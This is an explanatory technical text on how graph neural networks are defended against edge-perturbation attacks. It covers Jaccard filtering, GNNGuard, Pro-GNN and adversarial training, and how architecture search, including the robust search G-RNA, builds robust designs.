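Attackers mostly add edges, usually between unlike nodes, so many defences try to find the added edges and weaken them. Jaccard filtering, low-rank approximation and GNNGuard do this with a structure mask, an operation that deletes or down-weights edges before or during message passing. Graph powering changes which nodes exchange messages by adding links. All four later became options in the automatic search for robust architectures. Other defences change how the model trains, or replace the average in each layer with an aggregate that is harder to distort.

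### Jaccard filtering

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, used Nettack to change the edges of a single node in Cora-ML, and a GCN then misclassified the node with a confidence of 0.998. When they let the GCN learn a weight for every edge, it classified the node correctly with a confidence of 0.912. It had learned low weights for most of the edges between nodes with little in common. This suggested a simpler defence of measuring the similarity of linked nodes and deleting the edges between dissimilar ones before training.

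For nodes whose features mark which words occur in a paper, the measure is the Jaccard similarity:

$$J_{uv} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{11}+M_{10}+M_{01}}$$

$M_{11}$ is the number of words that occur in both papers, $M_{10}$ the number that occur only in the first, and $M_{01}$ the number that occur only in the second. If the first paper has 20 words from the vocabulary, the second has 15, and they share five, the similarity is $5/(5+15+10)$, or about 0.17. The formula leaves out words missing from both papers because each paper uses only a small part of the vocabulary, so counting them would make almost any two papers look alike.

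Wu and colleagues deleted only links between nodes with a similarity of zero. In one of their examples, Nettack attacked a node with three links by deleting a link with a similarity of 0.113 and adding two links to nodes that shared no words with it. The filter removes both added links but cannot restore the deleted one.

Wu and colleagues tested the filter on 40 target nodes per dataset. Under Nettack, it raised the GCN's accuracy on these nodes from 2.5% to 60% on Cora-ML and from 2.5% to 77.5% on CiteSeer. Accuracy on the clean graphs changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Results were similar under three other attacks, and they took this as a sign that the defence does not depend on the attack. But none of the four attacks was designed to evade the filter. An attacker can get past a threshold of zero by connecting the target to nodes that share a single word with it.

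The filter also needs informative features. PolBlogs has none, and researchers usually replace the missing feature matrix with an identity matrix. No two nodes then share a feature, so the filter would delete every edge.

### Low-rank approximation

Another way to clean a graph uses only its links. The singular value decomposition writes the adjacency matrix as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by size, and the defence keeps the $r$ largest:

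$$A = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top, \qquad A_r = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

The large singular values $\sigma_i$ belong to patterns that involve many nodes, such as a tightly linked community, so one stray link has little effect on them. For example, if two separate groups each have ten nodes, and every node links to itself and to all others in its group, the adjacency matrix has only two nonzero singular values, both equal to 10. If an attacker then links a node in one group to a node in the other, the two largest values become 10.1 and 9.9, and two small ones of about 0.9 appear. Keeping only the two largest reduces the weight of the false link from 1 to 0.19, while the genuine links keep weights close to 1.

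According to *DeepRobust* (2020), which describes a software library of attacks and defences, the idea came from the observation that Nettack's changes mainly affect the small singular values. Other attacks may not have the same effect. Real graphs are also less tidy than the example, and some useful links belong to small patterns that the approximation discards. In the experiments in *DefenseVGAE* (2020), low-rank approximation did not always perform well on clean data.

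### GNNGuard

The Jaccard filter compares the original features once. GNNGuard, which Zhang and Zitnik (2020) introduced in a paper of the same name, repeats the comparison in every layer with the current representations. It can be added to most message-passing models. In each layer it computes the cosine similarity of linked nodes and turns it into a weight:

$$s_{uv} = \frac{h_u \cdot h_v}{\|h_u\|\,\|h_v\|}, \qquad \alpha_{uv} = \frac{N_u}{N_u+1}\cdot\frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{w} s_{uw}}, \qquad \alpha_{uu} = \frac{1}{N_u+1}$$

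The sum runs over the neighbours of $u$, and $N_u$ is the number of those with nonzero similarity. Suppose a node has three neighbours with similarities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their weights are 0.45, 0.225 and 0.075, and the node's own weight is 0.25. A plain average would give all four nodes a weight of 0.25.

GNNGuard then prunes edges. Every edge has two weights, $\alpha_{uv}$ and $\alpha_{vu}$, because its endpoints have different neighbourhoods. A small trainable function converts the pair into a number between 0 and 1, and the layer drops the edge if the number is below a chosen threshold. Sudden changes to the graph between layers can make training unstable, so the final weight also keeps part of the previous layer's value:

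$$\omega_{uv}^{(k)} = \beta\,\omega_{uv}^{(k-1)} + (1-\beta)\,\hat{\alpha}_{uv}^{(k)}$$

where $\hat{\alpha}$ is the weight after pruning and the model learns $\beta$ during training.

Zhang and Zitnik tested it against poisoning attacks. The table shows a GCN's accuracy on 40 target nodes after Nettack changed as many edges at each node as the node originally had.

| Dataset | No defence | Jaccard filtering | Low-rank approximation | GNNGuard |
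|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 25.0% | 52.5% | 47.5% | 70.5% |
| CiteSeer | 17.5% | 43.5% | 61.5% | 72.0% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 23.5% | 30.5% | 37.0% | 42.5% |

Zhang and Zitnik write that GNNGuard restores accuracy to about its level before the attack, which was 72.1% on CiteSeer. However, that figure seems to be for the whole test set, while the attacks targeted only nodes that the model had classified correctly. Accuracy on those nodes was 100% before the attack, so more than a quarter of the attacks on CiteSeer still succeeded against GNNGuard. Pruning contributed more than the memory between layers, since accuracy on ogbn-arxiv was 35.0% without pruning and 40.5% without the memory.

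GNNGuard relies on homophily, but Zhang and Zitnik also made a version for graphs without it. It compares counts of the small link patterns around each node, such as triangles and stars, instead of node features. They tested it on artificial graphs in which a node's class was its structural role. Under attack, a GCN's accuracy was 38.5% without this defence and 71.5% with it. The similarity measure matched the way they had defined the classes, but on a real graph someone would first have to find out which measure fits.

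### Graph powering

Graph powering lets a node exchange information with nodes several steps away, and *Power up! Robust Graph Convolutional Network via Graph Powering* (2019) applied it to GCNs. Let $A^{[k]}$ have a 1 for every pair of nodes whose shortest connecting path has $k$ edges. In a simple form of the idea, the model averages over

$$\sum_{k=0}^{r} \theta_k A^{[k]}$$

where the weights $\theta_k$ set the influence of each distance. The assumption is that an attacker can change a node's direct links more easily than its wider surroundings. If he deletes the link between two nodes with a common neighbour, for instance, they are still two steps apart and still influence each other.

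Added links are a harder case for powering. Suppose a node has four neighbours of its own class, each with four further neighbours of that class, and an attacker adds six neighbours of another class. If only the node and its direct neighbours vote, the correct class loses five to six and the prediction flips. If nodes two steps away also vote, the result depends on how many other links the added neighbours have. When each has one, to a node of its own class, the correct class wins 21 to 12. When each has four such links, the correct class loses 21 to 30. Powering should help against attacks that, like Nettack, tend to add neighbours with few links, but it would benefit an attacker who chooses well-connected ones.

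### Learning a cleaner graph

Pro-GNN treats the graph itself as something to learn. It replaces $A$ with a matrix $S$ of edge weights and alternates between updating $S$ and updating the GNN's weights $\theta$. From the description that Mujkanovic and colleagues give, its objective is roughly

$$\min_{S,\theta}\ \|S-A\|_F^2 + a\|S\|_1 + b\|S\|_* + c\sum_{u,v}S_{uv}\|x_u-x_v\|^2 + d\,\ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(S,X),y\big)$$

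The first term keeps $S$ close to the graph the defender received. The term $\|S\|_1$, the sum of the entries, favours few edges, and $\|S\|_*$, the sum of the singular values, favours a low rank. The next term penalises edges between nodes with different features, and the last is the usual training loss. Pro-GNN combines the assumptions behind Jaccard filtering and low-rank approximation, but the labels can influence which edges it keeps. The constants $a$ to $d$ need tuning.

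When Metattack changed 25% of Cora's edges before training, Pro-GNN was 69.7% accurate, compared with 47.5% for a GCN (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *RGDM*). Pro-GNN is slow because every update of $S$ involves its singular values. On Cora, it completed 0.21 training epochs per millisecond, compared with 1.8 for a GCN (Ai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness of GNNs against Structural Attacks*).

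### Gaussian representations and robust averages

RGCN leaves the graph unchanged and represents each node by a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and a variance for each feature. When the model combines neighbours, it gives less weight to features with high variance. The hope is that misleading neighbours will have high variance. Training draws samples from the final distribution. Zhang and Zitnik tested RGCN on Cora, where it classified 21.5% of Nettack's targets correctly, slightly fewer than the undefended GCN. They suggest that the Gaussian layer cannot offset the damage when all the false edges surround one node.

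The Soft Median of Geisler and colleagues changes the average directly. It first finds the median of the neighbours' representations, feature by feature, and then takes a weighted mean in which neighbour $v$ has a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{c_v}{T\sqrt{m}}\right)$$

Here $c_v$ is the neighbour's distance from the median, $m$ is the number of features, and $T$ is a temperature. A very high temperature gives the ordinary mean, and a very low one approaches the median. With one feature and $T=1$, the values 1, 1, 1 and −1 have a Soft Median of 0.91 and a mean of 0.5. The method depends on genuine neighbours being in the majority and close together. It was combined with graph diffusion, which spreads edge weights over longer paths, and tested against PR-BCD and other attacks.

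### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training doesn't try to recognise bad edges. It looks for weights that work well on the worst graph within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{A' \in \Phi(A)}\ \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(A',X),\,y\big)$$

*DeepRobust* describes adversarial training as two alternating steps. The defender attacks the current model to increase its loss, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked graph. The same procedure works for changes to features.

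The inner maximum is as hard to find as any other attack, so defenders approximate it, for example with a few steps of projected gradient descent. A model may learn to resist that attack but remain vulnerable to a better one. The method also suits evasion better than poisoning, because after a poisoning attack the defender starts from a graph that already contains the attacker's changes. On a transductive benchmark, the model may also memorise the clean graph, as described earlier.

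### Defences since 2024

Recent work has looked for defences that are cheaper or that use new information. KCES, from Jia, Deng and colleagues (2025), removes edges without training any model. They object that similarity and rank are rules of thumb with no link to a model's expected error, and derive an edge score from an upper bound on the test error of a two-layer GNN. Let $\tilde{x}_i$ be node $i$'s features after averaging over its neighbours. The method computes

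$$H_{ij} = \frac{\tilde{x}_i^\top\tilde{x}_j\,\big(\pi-\arccos(\tilde{x}_i^\top\tilde{x}_j)\big)}{2\pi}, \qquad \text{GKC} = \frac{2}{n}\,y^\top H^{-1}y$$

where $y$ holds provisional labels from K-means clustering, so it needs no true labels. The quantity GKC, or graph kernel complexity, is large when nodes that look alike have different labels. For two nodes with averaged features of length one and a similarity of 0.9, it is about 2.3 if their labels are both +1 and 17.5 if one is +1 and the other −1. An edge's score is the absolute change in GKC when that edge alone disappears, and KCES deletes a chosen share of edges with the highest scores.

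Jia and colleagues say that this avoids heuristic assumptions about the graph. But the method still seems to favour homophily, because a link between two clusters makes the averaged features of its endpoints more alike while their labels differ, which raises GKC. Because the score is an absolute value, an edge whose removal would increase GKC can also rank highly. Jia and colleagues tested KCES against Metattack, Nettack, a min-max attack, DICE and random changes, and report better results than earlier defences. All of these attacks changed the graph before the defence ran, and none was designed to get around it.

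Ai and colleagues change only the order of training. They argue that harmful edges are tuned to the particular features in the dataset and do less damage when the model no longer relies on those features directly. One of their two strategies, structural fine-tuning, first trains the GNN with no edges, then trains it on the attacked graph for only three to five epochs, since longer training lets the attack take effect. The other, progressive structural training, starts with a random sample of the edges and adds more in stages. Under Metattack with 20% of edges changed, a GCN's accuracy on Cora rose from 64.2% to 79.4% with fine-tuning and 81.1% with progressive training.

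These gains are large for such a simple change, and both strategies can be added to other defences. The explanation is less certain than the results, because accuracy rose by only 1.5 points when Ai and colleagues added a little noise directly to the features. Their main tests used Metattack, a related poisoning attack called GraD, and PR-BCD, none of which was adapted to the new training. On ogbn-arxiv, PR-BCD with a 5% budget reduced the accuracy of every model they tested, including the Soft Median, to below 50%. A baseline that ignores the graph's structure reaches 55.5% on that dataset, although the training set-ups may differ.

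LLM4RGNN uses a language model to judge whether an edge makes sense. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, estimated that asking GPT-4 about every possible edge in PubMed would cost about $9.72 million. They instead had it assess 26,518 edges of another citation graph, rating each one's relevance from 1 to 6 with a short explanation. After discarding judgements that contradicted the known answer, they used the rest to train a smaller model that can run locally. This model scores the edges of a new graph so the defender can delete low-scoring ones. A lightweight classifier trained on its judgements then proposes missing edges, which the Jaccard filter cannot do.

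Even after an attack had changed 40% of the edges, the repaired graph sometimes gave better accuracy than the original clean graph, so some of the benefit must come from the language model's extra knowledge rather than from undoing the attack. The method needs meaningful text about each node, which a list of payments may not provide. Zhang and colleagues focused on poisoning attacks, and the malicious edges in the training examples came from Metattack, Nettack and a min-max attack. An attacker could look for pairs of texts that sound related but belong to different classes.

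The Robust Graph Diffusion Model of Wang and colleagues leaves the attacked edges in place and adds artificial nodes to the graph. An autoencoder learns a compressed description of each node and its links, filtering suspicious edges and favouring low-rank descriptions. A diffusion model generates new descriptions, which the autoencoder decodes into labelled nodes with links to real ones. Any GNN can train on the enlarged graph. With 25% of Cora's edges changed by Metattack, the added nodes raised a GCN's accuracy from 47.5% to 61.4%. SG-GSR, a much stronger defence, gained only 1.3 points. A GCN on the clean graph gained 1.7 points, so part of the improvement probably comes from having more labelled examples.

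Unlike most work described here, the study includes an adaptive attack. The attacker knew the generator and the classifier and could change the enlarged graph, including links to artificial nodes. Under the stronger version of this attack on Cora, SG-GSR was 76.9% accurate with the artificial nodes and 74.5% without them. Wang and colleagues caution that such tests do not show that the defence resists every adaptive attack, and that their theorem covers only a simple linear classifier.

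### Why one fixed defence may not be enough

Each of these methods depends on a guess about the attack or the graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues write that researchers commonly find a property that separates clean edges from adversarial ones, often by studying a single attack such as Nettack, and then build a filter based on it. Other attacks or graphs may lack that property. The table shows the accuracy Ai and colleagues reported after Metattack changed 20% of the edges.

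| Model | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no defence | 64.2% | 59.6% | 80.1% |
| Jaccard filtering | 75.2% | 66.5% | 70.5% |
| GNNGuard | 72.1% | 62.7% | 77.8% |
| RGCN | 70.7% | 63.1% | 72.3% |

All three defences helped on Cora and CiteSeer but did worse than no defence on PubMed, another homophilic citation graph under the same attack. Ai and colleagues suggest that purifying a graph can delete harmless edges along with harmful ones.

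The assumption that linked nodes are alike, called homophily, could be wrong for a graph even before an attack. If fraudsters deal mainly with honest victims, for example, a filter that deletes links between unlike accounts may remove the payments that would expose the fraud. A payment company would need to know which assumptions hold for its graph, and it cannot know the attack in advance. The argument for automated search is that it can try many combinations of defences on a given graph instead of relying on one designer's guess.

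## How does architecture search work, and why are its usual results fragile?

Neural architecture search (NAS) automatically chooses a network's design from a set defined by a researcher, called the search space. A search strategy decides which design to try next, and a performance estimate scores each design tried, usually by its accuracy on validation nodes, which are labelled nodes kept out of training. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), searches for GNNs differ from other searches mainly in their search space.

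The usual objective has two levels. In the form given by Xie, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Architecture Search for Graph Neural Networks*, who introduced the robust search G-RNA, it is

$$\alpha^* = \arg\max_{\alpha \in \mathcal{S}} \text{Acc}_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(\alpha), \alpha\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \theta^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_\theta \ell_{\text{train}}(\theta, \alpha)$$

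Here $\alpha$ is an architecture, $\mathcal{S}$ is the search space, and $\theta^*(\alpha)$ are the architecture's trained weights. As in a poisoning attack, each candidate requires a new training run.

The number of candidate architectures depends on which design choices the researcher includes. Zhao, Yao and Tu (2021), in *Search to aggregate neighborhood for graph neural network*, describe SANE, a method that designs three-layer GNNs. Each layer can aggregate neighbours in 11 ways and may or may not pass its output directly to the end of the network. The network then combines these outputs in one of three ways. That gives $11^3 \times 2^3 \times 3 = 31{,}944$ designs. Training 200 of them on Cora took 1,500 seconds, so at that rate training all of them would take just under three days.

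An earlier method, GraphNAS, also searches over layer sizes and other settings. Its options give 9,408 possible layers and up to 88.5 million two-layer networks. Evaluating them all at the same speed would take about 21 years.

### GraphNAS: learning from rewards

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *GraphNAS*, use reinforcement learning to decide which designs to try. A small recurrent network, the controller, generates a design one choice at a time. The search then trains that GNN and uses its validation accuracy $R$ as the controller's reward. Accuracy has no gradient with respect to a discrete choice, so GraphNAS adjusts the probabilities of the choices instead:

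$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}[R] \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T} (R-b)\,\nabla_\phi \ln P_\phi(m_t \mid m_1, \dots, m_{t-1})$$

The controller has weights $\phi$, $m_t$ is its $t$-th choice, and $b$ is a moving average of recent rewards. If a design scores 84% when the average is 81%, the update makes every choice in that design more likely, including any that did not help. The controller therefore needs many designs to learn from.

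After testing 1,000 designs, GraphNAS reached 84.2% on Cora, compared with 81.5% for a GCN and 82.0% for random search. On CiteSeer and PubMed it beat the best hand-designed network by only 0.1 points. Even these gains are open to doubt. The validation set had 500 nodes, so an accuracy near 82% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the best of 1,000 scores will be partly due to luck. Qin, Wang and colleagues also report in *Graph Differentiable Architecture Search with Structure Learning* (2021) that the GraphNAS code leaked test data, and they reran it for their own comparison.

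Nunes and Pappa (2020), in *Neural Architecture Search in Graph Neural Networks*, compared reinforcement learning and an evolutionary algorithm on seven datasets and found that both were about as accurate as random search. They question how many of the searched options matter.

### SANE: searching by gradient

SANE avoids training designs one at a time. It builds on Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, who made the choice of operation continuous so that gradient descent could optimise it. During the search, each position in the network computes every candidate operation and mixes the results:

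$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o \in \mathcal{O}} p_o\, o(x), \qquad p_o = \frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o' \in \mathcal{O}} \exp(\alpha_{o'})}$$

With two candidates whose parameters $\alpha_o$ are 1 and 0, the mixture is 73% of the first and 27% of the second. The search alternates between a gradient step on these parameters to reduce the validation loss and a step on the network's weights to reduce the training loss. In principle, the weights should be fully retrained before every step on the architecture, but SANE uses the current weights instead. At the end, the search keeps the operation with the largest parameter at each position and trains the resulting network from scratch.

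SANE took 14 seconds to search on Cora, compared with 3,240 for GraphNAS. Zhao and colleagues trained on 60% of the nodes, so accuracies were higher than in the original GraphNAS tests. SANE reached 89.3%, GraphNAS 88.4% and a GCN 88.1%, with standard deviations of around one point. Random search reached only 85.9%, although the space it searched included the GCN.

### Weight sharing and the ranking problem

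SANE is fast because its candidates share weights in a supernet, one large network that contains every candidate architecture. One-shot search also trains a supernet, but it can do so without mixing operations. Xie and colleagues use a version that trains one path at a time:

1. Build a network with every candidate operation at every position.
2. At each training step, pick one operation per position at random. These form a path.
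3. Compute the training loss for that path and update only the weights on it. Later paths that use the same operations start from the updated weights.
4. After training, freeze all the weights and score candidates by running their paths on the validation nodes.
5. Retrain the best candidates from scratch.

Step 4 needs no training, so the search can score thousands of designs. But the shared weights are a compromise between candidates. Suppose three candidates share a single weight $w$, where two have the loss $0.3+(w-1)^2$ and the third has $0.2+w^2$. With separate training, the third is best, with a loss of 0.2 compared with 0.3 for the others. Shared training minimises the average of the three losses, which gives $w=2/3$. The first two then have a loss of about 0.41 and the third has about 0.64, so the best candidate ranks last. Shared training could underrate a defence that filters edges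 in the same way if most other candidates leave the graph as it is.

Unequal training can also distort the ranking. With 11 aggregators to choose from, each receives about one eleventh of the updates, which disadvantages those that train slowly. Gao and colleagues noticed a related bias in GraphNAS. Designs that reuse trained weights get higher rewards, so the controller tends to favor the designs it tried first. They added periods in which the shared weights train on new designs while the controller stays fixed. They also limited which designs could share weights, because unrestricted sharing worked poorly for GNNs.

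It is unclear how often this changes the result on graphs. Zhao and colleagues ran GraphNAS with and without weight sharing on four datasets. In GraphNAS's own search space, sharing lowered the final score on all four, by 0.3 to 1.5 points. In SANE's smaller space, it raised two scores by about 0.7 points and lowered the other two by 0.1. These scores come from the selected designs after retraining, so they are only indirect evidence about the ranking.

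For image networks, *When NAS Meets Robustness* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work reporting that accuracy under shared weights rises nearly monotonically with accuracy after separate training. A search for robust designs also needs the shared weights to rank designs correctly by robustness, which a correct ranking by accuracy does not guarantee.

### GASSO: cleaning the graph during the search

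GASSO, the method of Qin and colleagues, learns edge weights at the same time as the architecture. Each existing edge has a parameter $G_{ij}$, which starts at 0.5 and which a sigmoid function converts into a weight between 0 and 1. The method chooses these parameters to minimise

$$\ell_s = \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} G_{ij}\,\|h_i-h_j\|^2 + \sum_{(i,j)} (G_{ij}-0.5)^2$$

where $h_i$ holds the predicted class probabilities of node $i$. For fixed predictions, the minimum is at $G_{ij} = 0.5 - \lambda\|h_i-h_j\|^2/2$, so an edge loses weight when the model expects its endpoints to belong to different classes. GASSO updates the network's weights, the architecture and the edges in turn, after a warm-up that trains only the network's weights. It then normally keeps the whole supernet as the final classifier, because this usually worked better than retraining a single design. Qin and colleagues suggest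 that the supernet acts as an ensemble.

On clean graphs, GASSO was 87.6% accurate on Cora and 79.6% on CiteSeer, slightly better than a GCN. Plain DARTS was worse than a GCN on both, by more than four points on CiteSeer.

Qin and colleagues then added random edges, up to the number the graph originally had. DARTS again did worse than a GCN on Cora and CiteSeer, but its accuracy on PubMed barely changed. GASSO did better than both on all three graphs, even though its cleaning was mild. At the highest noise level on Cora and CiteSeer, the random edges still had about 82.5% of the weight of the original ones. An attacker's edges are a harder test, since they can also corrupt the predictions GASSO uses to evaluate them.

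### Language models as controllers

More recent search methods have been designed for other goals. *SA-GNAS* (2024) focuses on efficiency on large graphs, and *NodeNAS* (2025) on data whose distribution changes after training. *LLM4GNAS* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit in which a language model replaces the controller. The model receives a prompt describing the available operations and how they may connect, then proposes ten designs. The toolkit trains them and adds their validation results to the next prompt, repeating the process for 15 rounds. To use a new search space, a researcher mostly has to rewrite the prompt.

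LLM4GNAS optimises a performance measure such as accuracy, not robustness. The paper mentions G-RNA's robustness metric among earlier work, but the toolkit does not use it.

Its gains in accuracy are also small. On a standard benchmark for graph architecture search, it reached 80.9% on Cora, compared with 79.7% for random search, and the difference was 0.4 points or less on CiteSeer, PubMed and ogbn-arxiv. These experiments used a March 2023 version of GPT-4, so a current model might do better. The toolkit can also use a language model to enrich the node features, which raised a GCN's accuracy on PubMed from 83.6% to 93.5% without changing the architecture.

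### What clean validation accuracy rewards

All these methods score a design on the graph they receive. If that graph is clean, two designs with the same validation accuracy get the same score, even if one fails after a few edges change. The search can still select a robust design, but only by chance or because robustness happens to correlate with accuracy.

The validation score can also favour the more vulnerable design. In the earlier averaging example, a node with two agreeing neighbours flips at the fourth hostile one. If the network counted the node's own score five times, the node would flip only at the eighth. But if the node's own features are misleading and give it a score of −1, the network with the extra weight misclassifies it even on the clean graph, while the plain average stays positive because of the two neighbours. If there are enough such nodes in the validation set, the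 search will choose the plain average.

That is an argument about incentives, but Qin and colleagues measured something close to it. They generated graphs with 600 nodes in ten classes and varied $\delta$, the probability of a link within a class divided by the probability of a link between classes. When $\delta$ was high, DARTS mostly chose message-passing operations. When it was low, DARTS preferred operations that ignore neighbours. They then tested designs found at one value of $\delta$ on graphs with another:

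| Search graph | Tested at $\delta=6$ | Tested at $\delta=4$ | Tested at $\delta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\delta=6$ | 93.4% | 80.6% | 55.1% |
| $\delta=4$ | 94.2% | 86.3% | 70.5% |
| $\delta=2$ | 86.8% | 85.8% | 84.8% |

About 40% of a node's neighbours share its class at $\delta=6$, and about 18% do at $\delta=2$. Designs found on the graphs with the most informative links lost 38 points when the links became less informative, while designs found at $\delta=2$ lost only two. Qin and colleagues attribute the first group's failure to be the best at $\delta=6$ to overconfidence in the links. The experiment did not include an attacker, and an attack changes particular edges rather than the overall ratio.

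Xie and colleagues' finding that designs from GraphNAS sometimes did worse under attack than a plain GCN supports this argument. The argument is weaker if the search runs on an already poisoned graph, because validation accuracy then reflects some of the damage and designs that cope with it can score higher. The mixed results of DARTS with random edges suggest that this feedback is unreliable.

### Robust search for image networks

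Researchers working on images had already added robustness to the search. In *Robust Neural Architecture Search*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) write that searched networks tend to be more vulnerable to attack than others. Their method adds a term that balances accuracy and robustness, and saves time by using noisy images instead of attacked ones.

According to Xie and colleagues, the first such study was by Guo and colleagues, who developed RobNets. They searched over the internal wiring of a small block that repeats throughout the network. Each connection in the block could contain a convolution, an unchanged copy of its input, both or neither, which gave roughly $10^8$ designs. They trained the supernet adversarially. At each step they picked a random design from it, attacked that design by projected gradient descent, and trained it on the attacked images. They then sampled 1,000 designs,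 fine-tuned each for three epochs and measured its accuracy under attack.

Densely connected designs were more robust. Part of this correlation may be due to size, because denser blocks usually contain more convolutions and therefore more parameters, which also tend to improve robustness. But size cannot explain everything, because the best RobNet was more robust than a larger network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, it had 5.5 million parameters and was 52.6% accurate under the strongest attack. DenseNet-121, the best hand-made network in the comparison, had 7 million and was 47.5% accurate. Both received the same adversarial training, and their accuracy on clean images was almost identical. The RobNet design also did better than two standard networks on three other image datasets after training on each.

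DSRNA (2021) made robustness part of a differentiable search. Xie and colleagues say it uses two differentiable robustness measures, so the search can improve them directly.

The procedure of training a supernet, attacking candidates and ranking them can carry over to graphs, but the findings may not. Guo and colleagues allowed small changes to every pixel's value but not to its position, so each pixel kept the same neighbours. An attacker on a graph changes which nodes are neighbours. Dense wiring between a network's layers does not remove false edges from the data, and an image convolution does not need an operation for removing them.

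RobNets were also tested only against evasion attacks, and adversarial training is better suited to those than to poisoning. Xie and colleagues designed a new search space for graphs and used neither adversarial training nor DSRNA's continuous mixture of operations.

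## How does a search for robust architectures work?

G-RNA, the method of Xie and colleagues, keeps validation accuracy in the search objective and adds a term for robustness:

$$\alpha^* = \arg\max_{\alpha \in \mathcal{S}}\ \text{Acc}_{\text{val}}(\alpha) + \lambda R(\alpha)$$

The robustness metric $R$ is the negative of the average change in a design's predictions after the graph is perturbed, so it is at most zero. The constant $\lambda$ determines how much accuracy is traded for more stable predictions. The objective is useful only if the search space contains designs that can resist an attack and $R$ can be estimated for each candidate design with little computation.

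### What the search can choose

Every design consists of up to three message-passing layers. Each layer computes

$$h_i^{(l)} = \sigma\Big(W^{(l)}\,\text{Comb}\big(h_i^{(l-1)},\ \text{Aggr}\big(m_{ij}^{(l)}\, e_{ij}^{(l)}\, h_j^{(l-1)}\big)\big)\Big)$$

where the aggregation covers node $i$ itself and all its neighbours $j$. Two numbers scale each message. The structure mask supplies $m_{ij}$, which is meant to be low for suspicious edges, and $e_{ij}$ is an ordinary message weight, which Xie and colleagues call a correlation coefficient. The search can adjust six components:

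| Component | What it decides | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Structure mask | Which edges to delete or down-weight | None, low-rank approximation, Jaccard filtering, GNNGuard, graph powering |
| Correlation coefficient | The weight of each message | Identity, GCN, GAT, GAT-Sym, Cos, Linear, Gene-Linear |
| Neighbour aggregator | How to merge the messages | Sum, mean, maximum |
| Combine function | How to add the node's own representation | Identity, GIN, SAGE |
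| Skip connection | Whether the layer's output goes directly to the end of the network | Yes, no |
| Layer aggregator | How to merge the outputs of the layers | Concatenation, maximum, LSTM |

The Identity coefficient gives every message a weight of one, and the GCN coefficient uses the degree-based weight $1/\sqrt{d_id_j}$. The other five coefficients use weights learned from node representations. GAT, for instance, applies a learned function to both endpoints, and GAT-Sym adds the results for the two directions of an edge. SAGE gives the node's own representation and its neighbours' messages separate trainable weights, while GIN adds the two and passes the sum through a small neural network. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which here processes the layers' outputs one after another.

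Low-rank approximation and Jaccard filtering are available only in the first layer, where they clean the graph before any messages pass. The first layer therefore has $5 \times 7 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 = 630$ versions, and each later layer has $3 \times 7 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 = 378$. With three layer aggregators, the total is

$$630 \times 378 \times 378 \times 3 \approx 270 \text{ million}$$

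Training every design would take about 64 years at 7.5 seconds each, the speed at which Zhao and colleagues trained theirs on Cora. But many of the designs are duplicates. If the third layer has no skip connection, nothing it computes reaches the output, so its other settings make no difference. The search also chooses a network's depth this way. Counting each set of duplicates as one design leaves about 135 million.

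The search space includes several existing networks. A GCN layer uses the GCN coefficient, a sum and the identity combine function, with no mask. Using GNNGuard as the mask turns it into a GNNGuard layer. The search can therefore rediscover a hand-made defence if nothing else works better. It can also combine defences, for example by filtering edges in the first layer and reweighting the remaining ones in the second.

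### Masks that can only remove

G-RNA applies every mask in the same way:

$$M^{(l)} = \mathcal{D}\big(A^{(l-1)}\big), \qquad A^{(l)} = A \odot M^{(l)}$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the chosen defence, and $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. $A^{(l)}$ must have a zero wherever the original matrix $A$ has one, so no mask can add an edge or restore one that an attacker has deleted. This limitation matters less because attackers mostly add edges.

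In its original form, graph powering adds links between nodes several steps apart. In this formula, multiplication by $A$ removes those links, so powering only adjusts the weights of existing edges. Xie and colleagues use powers up to two, and the entry of $A^2$ for a pair of nodes is the number of neighbours they have in common. Powering can thus give more weight to links between nodes with many common neighbours. This may well help, since a false link between two communities will often join nodes with no common neighbours.

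The other masks also have fixed settings. Low-rank approximation keeps the 20 largest singular values, and the Jaccard filter deletes edges between nodes whose similarity is below 0.01. If two papers contain 20 and 15 vocabulary words and share only one, their similarity is $1/34$, or about 0.03, so the filter would keep the edge between them. The search can include or omit the filter but cannot make it stricter. Jaccard similarity needs binary features. AutoGL, a software library that includes a version of G-RNA, uses cosine similarity with the same threshold for real-valued features.

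### From the supernet to the final design

The procedure has six steps, with the settings that Xie and colleagues used:

1. Build a supernet with every option in each of three layers and train it on the clean graph for 1,000 epochs, one random path at a time.
2. Make five perturbed copies of the graph by randomly changing 5% of its edges.
3. Create 50 candidate designs. Use the supernet's weights, without further training, to compute each one's validation accuracy and its predictions on the clean and perturbed graphs.
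4. Keep the ten candidates with the highest $\text{Acc}_{\text{val}} + \lambda R$. Produce 25 new designs by crossover, which mixes the choices of two parents, and 25 by mutation, which changes some of one parent's choices at random.
5. Score the 50 new designs and repeat step 4 until the search reaches its iteration limit.
6. Retrain the best five designs from scratch and tune their hyperparameters.

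Each candidate in step 3 needs only six passes through the network, one on the clean graph and five on the perturbed ones. On Cora, the method took 2.23 hours, compared with 4.12 for GraphNAS, which trains its candidates. Pro-GNN, a single defence with no architecture search, took 0.22 hours. Xie and colleagues acknowledge the long running time as a limitation that many search methods share.

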